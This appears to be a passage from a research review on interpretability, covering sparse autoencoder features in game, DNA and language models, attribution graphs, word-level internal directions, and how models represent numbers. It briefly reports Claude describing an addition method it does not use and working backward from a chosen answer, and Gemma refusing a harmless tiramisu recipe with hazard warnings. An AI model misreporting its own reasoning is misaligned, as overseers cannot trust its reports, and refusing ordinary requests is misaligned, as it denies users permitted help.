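Linear probes scored higher than the autoencoders on every measure, so the autoencoder features miss some of the board information that the activations contain. A low score for features found without labels may therefore be due to the autoencoder rather than the network. Training on random games was enough to produce describable features in the Othello network. That network also scored higher than the chess network, but this doesn't show that random games are better than human games, because Othello is simpler and has far fewer properties to match, and even the untrained Othello network scored higher than the untrained chess network.

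*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports autoencoder features in an Othello model for the colour and stability of discs. Human players care about stability because a stable disc can't be flipped. But people invented Othello and chess and already had names for what happens on the board, so DNA, which nobody designed, is a stronger test.

### Features in DNA models

DNA is a long sequence made up of four chemical letters. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a model, Evo 2, to predict the next letter, using 9 trillion base pairs from organisms including bacteria, plants and animals. They released it in 2025 and described it in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026).

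An autoencoder for one layer of Evo 2 turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, according to *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026). Some correspond to structures biologists already knew. ScienceBlog reports features for the division of genes into exons, which cells keep when they use a gene, and introns, which they cut out. Another feature is associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

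*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for models that detect prophages, independently tested the prophage feature and found that in some bacterial genomes it is active almost exactly where the prophages are, while in others it is noisy or active in the wrong places. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier built on Evo 2 to detect prophages scored 0.680. The feature's score is impressive given that an autoencoder found it without labels, but "prophage" is clearly not a complete description of when it is active.

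Researchers can't describe most DNA features by looking at the inputs, so they compare the features with databases instead. Goodfire, a company that worked on Evo 2's features, points out that nobody can see what a DNA sequence means at a glance, as one can with text. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) takes known sites on human chromosome 14 where proteins attach to DNA and regulate genes, and labels every letter as inside or outside such a site. It then treats each feature as active or inactive at each letter and calculates precision, recall and F1, much as in the board games. The approach comes from InterPLM, which applied it to models of proteins, where the sequence consists of amino acids.

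The number of features with no known match depends on how widely researchers have searched. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* compares its results with 15 biologically relevant Evo 2 features from earlier work. These are useful examples from a total of 32,768 features, not a count of every match.

Geneformer is a related model that learns from the activity of genes in single cells instead of from DNA sequences. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares its features with five databases of gene functions and interactions. Of the 82,525 features that were ever active, 43,241 (52.4 per cent) had at least one statistically significant match. A match means that the genes behind a feature have something known in common, but the feature may also represent something else. The study found much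 less in the features about how genes regulate one another.

A feature without a match might be a discovery, but it might also be noise, a mixture of known things or a product of the autoencoder's settings. *SAE-RNA* (2025) found features in an RNA model that match known structures, such as the hairpins that form when a strand folds back on itself, but doesn't claim any new biological concepts. It recommends first checking whether a feature survives changes to the autoencoder and whether altering the relevant part of the sequence has the expected effect. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that includes such an autoencoder, calls this use an initial step, not a validated tool for biological discovery. Calling a feature a discovery would also require biological evidence, just as an unfamiliar plan in AlphaZero needs to win games.

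Even so, some of Evo 2's features correspond to concepts that biologists had formed independently. This is a counterexample to the claim that a network is readable only if people made its data, and it fits both the convergence view and the diversity view.

It is much less clear whether DNA features are as easy to describe as those of a language model. A feature can match a database entry only if biologists have already recorded the concept, while a person can describe a text feature in any words that fit. Geneformer's 52.4 per cent therefore can't be compared with the share of text features that people find interpretable. Even if text features were easier to describe, the reason might be that researchers can read the inputs, not that human text leads to better-organised activations. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on a language that the raters can't read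 and giving them only a database of annotations. If its features then seemed as obscure as those of a DNA model, much of the advantage of human text would come from the raters' knowledge rather than from the network.

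## Human-readable features in language models

The inputs to a language model are sentences, so anyone can see what a feature responds to without a database. Researchers have named features for cities, people, emotions and programming errors, and steering shows that many of these affect what the model writes. More recent experiments suggest that language models do some of their reasoning with internal directions that correspond to single words. But these directions account for only a small part of a model's activity, and text also helps researchers in ways unrelated to whether a model works like a person.

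### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early work with sparse autoencoders used very small language models, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, this was true of about 65 per cent, which left roughly 12 million working features.

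To test descriptions, Templeton and colleagues took four features that seemed easy to describe and collected about 1,000 activations of each. They asked another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each description fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The descriptions fitted very well where the features were strongly active and less well where they were weakly active. For example, the feature they called "transit infrastructure" responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, but it also responds weakly to instructions about which holes to use when assembling machine parts.

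These ratings measure something close to precision. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring the equivalent of recall, which is how reliably a feature is active on text that fits its description. As a basic check, they took the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text, so it must represent more than a particular string of letters.

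Four hand-picked features can't show how easy the rest are to describe, so Templeton and colleagues also tested 100 features and 100 single neurons chosen at random. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons. Leela's features had a similar advantage over neurons in chess players' ratings. Both results show that the method improves on looking at neurons, but not that most of the network can be described.

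### Steering with a feature for programming errors

One of the features is active on mistakes in computer code. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it in a short Python function that adds two numbers but misspells the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature was active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and on errors such as dividing by zero. It was inactive when they put the misspelled word in an ordinary English sentence, so it doesn't detect typos in general.

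The researchers then set the feature to three times its normal maximum while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they made the feature strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the result that the program would have produced without the mistake. In one version of the experiment it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. The effects matched the feature's description in both directions, which is good evidence on the causal measure.

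Setting a feature to several times its normal maximum may put the network into states that no real text would produce. Removing a feature that is already active is a gentler test. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared the scores for "sad" and "happy". Among the active features, a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness reduced the lead of "sad" the most when removed. Some of the most active features mattered much less, including one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be". A list of the most active features may therefore be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer.

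The researchers also found that some concepts had no feature of their own. The model could name every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the text. As a rough rule, a concept that makes up a fraction f of the text is more likely than not to have a feature once the dictionary has about 1/f working features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

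A model may represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A missing feature therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, but it does make the dictionary an incomplete list of the model's concepts. The researchers acknowledge this and say they also lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation.

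### From features to attribution graphs

Removing features one at a time is slow, because each removal requires another run of the model. Attribution gives a quick estimate instead. Suppose a feature has value f and direction d, and g is the gradient, which records how much the lead of one answer over another changes with each activation. The feature's estimated contribution to that lead is

f × (g · d)

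With f = 4, d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (0.5, 0.25), g · d is 0.5 and the contribution is 2. Removing the feature should therefore reduce the lead by about 2, if the effect is proportional to the change. In the examples where Templeton and colleagues also removed every active feature, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.8.

An attribution graph extends this calculation to the effects of features on one another, so that researchers can follow a path from the prompt to the answer. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the model answers in two steps, the graph should show Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If the model has memorised a link between the two cities, the path should go directly from Dallas to Austin. The researcher can test the two-step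 explanation by replacing the Texas features with California features, which should change the answer to "Sacramento".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used sparse features to study what a model represents while it performs tasks such as writing a poem or adding numbers. Peng and colleagues present this work as one of the main successes of sparse features, because the researchers didn't need to know in advance which concepts they would find. Their examples of named features range from "Byzantine Empire" to "can't answer".

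Each graph, however, explains one output in one context, and the model may handle similar questions differently. A graph can also leave out whatever its features fail to reconstruct. Changing the intermediate step in many questions and checking whether the answers change as predicted would be stronger evidence.

### Reading words from the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports tests of this kind on several versions of Claude. Its method starts with the model's own vocabulary rather than a learned dictionary of features. A fixed matrix W at the end of a language model turns the final activations into a score for every token. An older technique, the logit lens, applies W to activations from earlier layers, but those layers may represent information differently from the final layer.

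Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations affects the final activations, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix J. For an activation vector h, the lens then computes

softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-ranked tokens are the ones that h tends to make more likely, now or later in the text.

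This example leaves out norm and softmax. Suppose h = (1, 2) and J has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Then J · h = (1, 4). If the row of W for "ant" is (1, 0) and the row for "spider" is (0, 1), the scores are 1 for "ant" and 4 for "spider". The logit lens, which doesn't use J, would give scores of 1 and 2.

One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the two words had the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn (5, 1, 4) into (1, 5, 4). The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

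To test how often exchanges like replacing Texas with California work, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the method on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging the intermediate concept (here, the animal) typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8", exchanging the animals would change the answer without any reasoning from animals to legs, and both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

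### A small part with a large effect

A direction that matches a word may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part built from at most 25 word directions, and a remainder. The first part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

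They exchanged each part separately in 90 two-step questions and counted how often the new answer came top.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---:|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part built from word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder lost most of its effect once it could no longer alter the word directions in later layers. So for these questions, the model seems to reason mainly through the small part that matches words, even though most of its representation of China is in the remainder. An ordinary probe might detect either part, and a high score wouldn't show which one the model uses.

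The results for verbal reports were even clearer. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the word-based part, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few word directions can produce the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes available for speech and reasoning once many parts of the brain can access it. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces the idea by contrasting deliberate plans with the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture. The evidence that some of the network is readable in words doesn't depend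 on this comparison.

The same structure exists before the model is trained to be a chatbot, so predicting text is enough to produce it. The finding is therefore relevant to the human-data explanation, but it doesn't rule out that other kinds of data could produce such a structure.

### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, and about 25 word directions are typically active in it at a time. Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model can do without it. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

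In another experiment, the model continued text that had line breaks at regular intervals. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, although the lens showed no numbers for line length. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and changing them changed the model's answer. The model evidently had the information in both cases, but in a form the lens could read only when the task required a number.

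Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token had equally uneven effects. The most severe version reduced accuracy on multi-step questions nearly to zero and made translation and summaries much worse. It hardly affected the model's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or to answer multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that were hardly affected "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate thought. They acknowledge that they can't reliably predict which tasks will need the J-space, so the distinction still partly restates the results.

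Activity outside the J-space may still be readable. Gurnee and colleagues found that most sparse autoencoder features lie outside it, and that these are mainly for grammar and keeping track of the text. A linguist might easily describe such features even though the model can't report them. The 10 per cent covered by this one method therefore doesn't measure how much of the whole network is readable.

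Even within its range, the lens gives only a list of tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection" (hiding instructions to a model in text it will read) appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear clearly. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives little meaningful output, and some results from later layers make no sense either. The researchers haven't measured how often that happens.

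Exchanging words also works less reliably for some concepts than for others. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the change was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words poorly. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't line up with the words.

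### How text helps the reader

In a language model, the examples that activate a feature are sentences. Peng and colleagues give the passages that activate a feature for the Byzantine Empire, which mention Constantinople, Byzantine art and the Eastern Roman Empire in English, French and Spanish. Anyone who can read these passages can guess the feature's description. By contrast, a reader can't tell from a chess position which of its many properties activated a feature.

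Another language model can also read the examples, write descriptions and test them on new text, as Claude 3 Opus did for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues found that language models couldn't do this reliably for chess. If half the features in each network stood for a single clear concept, researchers would probably still name far more of them in the language model, because naming each one there takes less time and expertise. That difference would come from the readers and their tools, so it wouldn't show that the language model's computation is more human.

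A language model's output layer also helps, because it links internal directions to words. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) treats language models and game-playing networks alike, since in both the last layer turns activations into scores for tokens or actions. But a language model's vocabulary includes words for animals, countries, feelings and errors, whereas AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs are moves, so it has no output for "the king is exposed" that a researcher could trace back through the layers.

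Sandmann and colleagues in effect applied the logit lens to Leela when they read moves from its middle layers. This showed which move scored highest at each layer but not why, so they had to use concepts from Stockfish's code. Look-ahead may have been easier to find in chess networks partly because its intermediate steps are moves, which a chess network's outputs can represent.

The output layer helps people read a language model, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it may also shape the network. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it may be useful to keep intermediate results in a form close to words, which later layers can use with little translation. Another possible reason, they add, is that the model's inputs and outputs are both text. If either suggestion is right, training on text makes part of the network itself readable, as well as making it easier to inspect.

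Their experiments partly support this, because the part of a concept that matches words affects reasoning far more than the rest. But a lens built from the vocabulary can find only words, and the researchers accept that the full workspace may contain more. They predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual component. By the same reasoning, a chess network might store intermediate results in a form close to moves. Applying a Jacobian lens to a chess network would show whether its outputs shape its internal representations in a similar way.

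Words in a model's middle layers don't imply that it thinks like a person either. A model that represents "spider" on the way to "8" shares an intermediate conclusion with a person who answers the question, but it may reach that conclusion very differently. The finding also doesn't show whether the words appear because people wrote the training data or because the model uses a human vocabulary. A model trained only on software-generated English would have the same output words.

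### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in several comparisons. Peng and colleagues describe one by Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's activations directly. In another comparison, by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods were better than a sparse autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

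Peng and colleagues reply that these tests start with a known concept, whereas sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. An autoencoder's features can't contain more information about a text than the activations they came from, so a classifier trained on the activations has an advantage, but it can't be used to find out which concepts to look for. This is a good defence of using autoencoders to describe an unfamiliar network. It is less helpful on the causal measure, because a feature with a good description may still be a poor way to control the model.

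The weakness isn't specific to language, since linear probes also beat autoencoders in Karvonen and colleagues' board-game tests.

The features may also reflect only the network's input, rather than anything the network has learned. Even a network with random weights passes on information about its input words, so an autoencoder trained on it could produce a feature that is active on "Paris" and easy to describe. Xiao and Wilson cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026) among the critiques calling for comparisons with random baselines. The comparison with neurons in *Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't provide such a baseline, because both the features and the neurons came from the trained model.

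Other evidence partly answers this objection. Karvonen and colleagues also tested untrained networks, whose features could reconstruct hardly any of the board. For language models, the best evidence comes from experiments that activate a feature and observe the effect. Activating one feature made a model report an error in correct code, which would be unlikely if the feature merely reflected the input. But researchers have done such experiments on only a tiny fraction of the millions of features, so we don't know whether the rest also affect what a model does.

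### Features that depend on the dictionary

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, which split into two in the middle-sized autoencoder and into eleven narrower features in the largest. Some features, such as a group for earthquakes, appeared only in the larger dictionaries. Xiao and Wilson cite Leask and colleagues (2025) as criticizing the idea that features are canonical, meaning that the network has one correct list of them.

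One reply is that a feature for San Francisco can be accurate even if a larger dictionary has separate features for the city's districts. If so, the number of features is a poor measure of the number of concepts in a network. Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features and Leela has roughly half a million, but it would be wrong to conclude that the language model has about 70 times as many readable concepts.

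The features can also depend on how the activations are scaled before training. Xiao and Wilson tested this with artificial data made from 16 known directions. They trained autoencoders on the same information in different coordinates, some of which stretched certain directions 100 times more than others. They then scored how closely the learned directions matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.84 when the coordinates were those used to generate the data, but only about 0.5 when the stretching was fully mismatched. No single choice of coordinates was always best. In a real network, nobody knows the true directions, so researchers can't check their choice this way.

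A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but doesn't remove it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. It is hard to know how serious this is, because variance is a poor measure of importance. The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance, yet removing its strongest directions ruins multi-step reasoning. The unexplained part could be mostly noise or could contain something just as important. The same uncertainty applies to Leela's replacement layers.

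### Concepts with curved shapes

Sparse autoencoders work best if each concept has its own direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that many concepts instead have a curved shape, or manifold. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle. Colours form a bowl-like surface, where hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies separately. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect what the model does.

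A single direction can't represent a circle. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same value along the direction (1, 0), the cosine of that angle, which is about 0.62. Adding the direction (0, 1) separates them, because they lie on opposite sides of the horizontal axis.

Bhalla and colleagues describe two good ways for an autoencoder to handle such a shape. A small group of features can together cover all of it, or each feature can cover its own section. They found that real autoencoders often mix the two. Some features cover very narrow ranges while others overlap, so the overall shape is hard to see from any single feature.

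They argue that this explains several earlier disappointing results. Two training runs can divide the same circle differently, which makes the features look unstable. Steering with one feature can push the activations off the curve, and a description based on one feature can miss what the group represents. To address this, they look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and have recovered known shapes this way without labels.

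If they are right, the autoencoders may have preserved more of the network's structure than their critics thought. But the reply also makes the earlier successes less impressive, because a clear description of one feature may cover only a fragment of a concept. The same could be true in chess, where king safety varies by degrees. Some of the narrow features Lin and colleagues found in Leela might be sections of a single curved shape.

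## Methods in language models that differ from human ones

Language models also use methods that people don't. The best-studied example is addition. Several models represent numbers as points on circles and seem to add them by rotation, whereas people learn to add column by column. Researchers can describe this method in ordinary mathematics, so a method can differ from the human one and still be readable. It is less clear whether language models hold concepts that are new to experts, as AlphaZero may.

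### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. All three models take each of these numbers as a single token, so 36 isn't split into a 3 and a 6.

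In GPT-J's activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as a steady drift as numbers grow from 0 to 99. They added a pattern with a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. A repeating pattern amounts to a position on a circle. On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

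so each step of 1 is a turn of 360/T degrees. The steady drift adds a straight line, and a circle drawn out along a line is a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. In 36 + 59, for example, only the last digits matter on the circle with period 10, where each step is 36 degrees. So 36 is at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees and 59 is at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. The sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. Their sum is 342 degrees, which is the position of 95.

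The other circles help because neighbouring answers on the large circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error there would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart. The line distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which share the same point on all four circles.

The activations contain coordinates rather than angles, so a network would have to combine the coordinates, for instance with the identity

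cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 216 and 324 degrees, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activations with the original number's point on the fitted helix. If the helix contains the information the model uses, the score of the original answer should rise. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied all the original activations. Using the helix's circles without its line gave 6.83, and an equally large set of directions from a standard statistical method gave 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which shows that the shape isn't flexible enough to fit just any data.

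The helix did worse than the statistical method on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models' representation of numbers probably has further structure that these tasks use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. A few attention heads carry the helices of the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into token scores. When the researchers kept 1 per cent of the neurons and set the others to their average values, GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from the helices, it kept about three-quarters of that performance. This is good coverage for a single task, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so it is still a guess that GPT-J uses the trigonometric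 identity.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models do arithmetic using many narrow rules in particular neurons, much like the local rules in Othello-GPT. Both accounts may be partly right, since they accept that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses. The answer helix had less influence in Llama than in the other two models. Gemma 2 9B reads every digit as a separate token, so it must need some additional method.

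### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study how Claude adds 36 and 59. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, a feature on one path represents adding a number near 40 to one near 50, a feature on another represents a last digit of 5, and together they produce 95. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5, so neither path has to calculate the whole answer. The graph may leave out part of the calculation, because when the features behind it replace the model's MLPs, they reproduce its output in only about half of cases.

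Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describe a similar division of labour between patterns with long periods, which approximate the size of the answer, and patterns with short periods, which determine facts such as whether it is odd or even. They attribute the first job mainly to MLPs and the second mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the computation in GPT-J. The studies' findings are more consistent on how the models represent numbers than on which parts of the network add them.

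When asked how it added the numbers, Claude instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, according to Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it learned to add by predicting answers, and nothing in that training requires the two to match. In another example from the post, Claude settles on the number a calculation should reach and then works out steps that lead to it. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of what it computes.

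Lindsey and colleagues found another unfamiliar method when they hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words and asked Claude to put the letters together. Claude wrote the word correctly, but separate paths in the network supplied the letters, and the network never combined them into a representation of the whole word before writing it. A person who had worked out the letters would normally recognise the word first.

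Other methods look more like human ones. Claude wrote a couplet in which the first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". Peng and colleagues report that features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme, as human poets often do. Whether a model's method resembles a person's seems to depend on the task.

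### Where the circles come from

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already found circles in small transformers trained only on modular addition. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 50 gives 37. Without training on any human text, these networks also turned addition into rotation around a circle. The researchers confirmed this by removing the relevant patterns.

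Other kinds of network learn something similar. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, again using repeating patterns and trigonometric identities. There is also a mathematical reason to expect circles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have proved this solution maximises the margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the best wrong answer's score. The method does not require human text, which supports the convergence view.

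A circle is the obvious shape for modular addition because the answers repeat in a cycle, but ordinary sums keep growing, so a straight line would be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that language models use circles anyway because their linear representation of a number's size is too noisy for exact answers. They compare this to people adding with decimal digits rather than a slide rule.

Small transformers trained on modular addition also use different circles from language models. They settle on three to eight frequencies, and nothing in the task ties these to decimal digits. The periods in language models (2, 5, 10 and 100) all fit the way people write numbers. The use of rotation therefore seems to come from the problem, and the choice of periods from human notation. Zhou and colleagues' finding that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism fits this explanation. But a program that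 printed decimal sums would supply the same notation, so the periods aren't evidence that a network needs human writing to learn them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the decimal system is a kind of helix, because the last digit repeats every 10 numbers while the numbers keep growing. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper also works out the last digit separately but, unlike the models, then carries the 1. The models' method is therefore unusual but still partly like the human one.

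Training does not always lead to the same method. Some small transformers use a variant called the Pizza algorithm, which works from half the combined angle. Changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) cautions that the kind of analysis that worked for modular addition is specific to that task.

A network can look unreadable until researchers try the right concept, as Othello-GPT did before they tried "mine" and "yours". The same happened with networks trained on modular multiplication. Researchers had found no simple pattern in them and suspected a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had looked for patterns suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication reveals a simple structure, because the network turns multiplication into addition. For example, if only remainders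 after division by 7 count, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. The powers repeat every six steps, so the exponents also fit on a circle.

### How models and people group things

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared concepts instead of methods. They used three psychology studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fit a category. A robin, for instance, is a very typical bird. Together, the studies covered 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took each item's embedding from more than 40 models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an item. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into as many groups as people had used.

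The measure of the match is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. It averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and learn mainly from which words appear near each other, did about as well as modern models. A network can evidently learn rough human categories from simple statistics of text.

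The models did worse at ranking the items within a category. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close their embeddings were to that of the category's name, and compared the order with people's ratings of how typical each item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and only 0.38 for BERT. This may underestimate the models, because closeness to one word is a crude measure of typicality. A probe trained on the ratings might find typicality in another direction.

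Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping with

L = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n] + D

where N is the number of items, n is the size of each group, and D is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group. The part in brackets measures how much a group's name reveals about which item it refers to. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and in four groups of two they give 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A low L therefore means a few compact groups. The groups from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories for every number of groups tested.

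This is weak evidence that models and people think differently. The k-means algorithm looks for groups with small distances to the centre, so it directly lowers D. People's ratings contain no distances, so D for the human categories has to come from embeddings that the people never saw. The algorithm's groups would probably score better even if models and people organised concepts in much the same way. The poor match on typicality is more interesting, because these models learned from human text and still differ from people on which birds are most typical.

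### New words for a model's concepts

A familiar label can mislead people if a model's concept only partly matches the human one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of a neuron that OpenAI researchers named after sentiment because it tracked whether a text was positive. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would remind people that the model's concept may differ from theirs, and would make that concept easier to discuss and to combine with others.

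One objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap should widen, because systems that outperform people must know things people don't. Another objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. They accept that this may be true, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". This is a fair reply, but if a long description is enough, people could understand the concept without the new word, which would then be mainly a convenience.

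In their experiments, they added a word to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To study what makes Google's Gemma rate an answer highly, they had it rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma's answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by its own rating when the request was for an answer "extremely" like the new word, and 3.2 when it was for one "extremely not" like it. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" like the word, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. It often gave refusals its lowest ratings. The word revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, but the difference in ratings is modest, and the idea that a refusal is a bad answer is already familiar to people.

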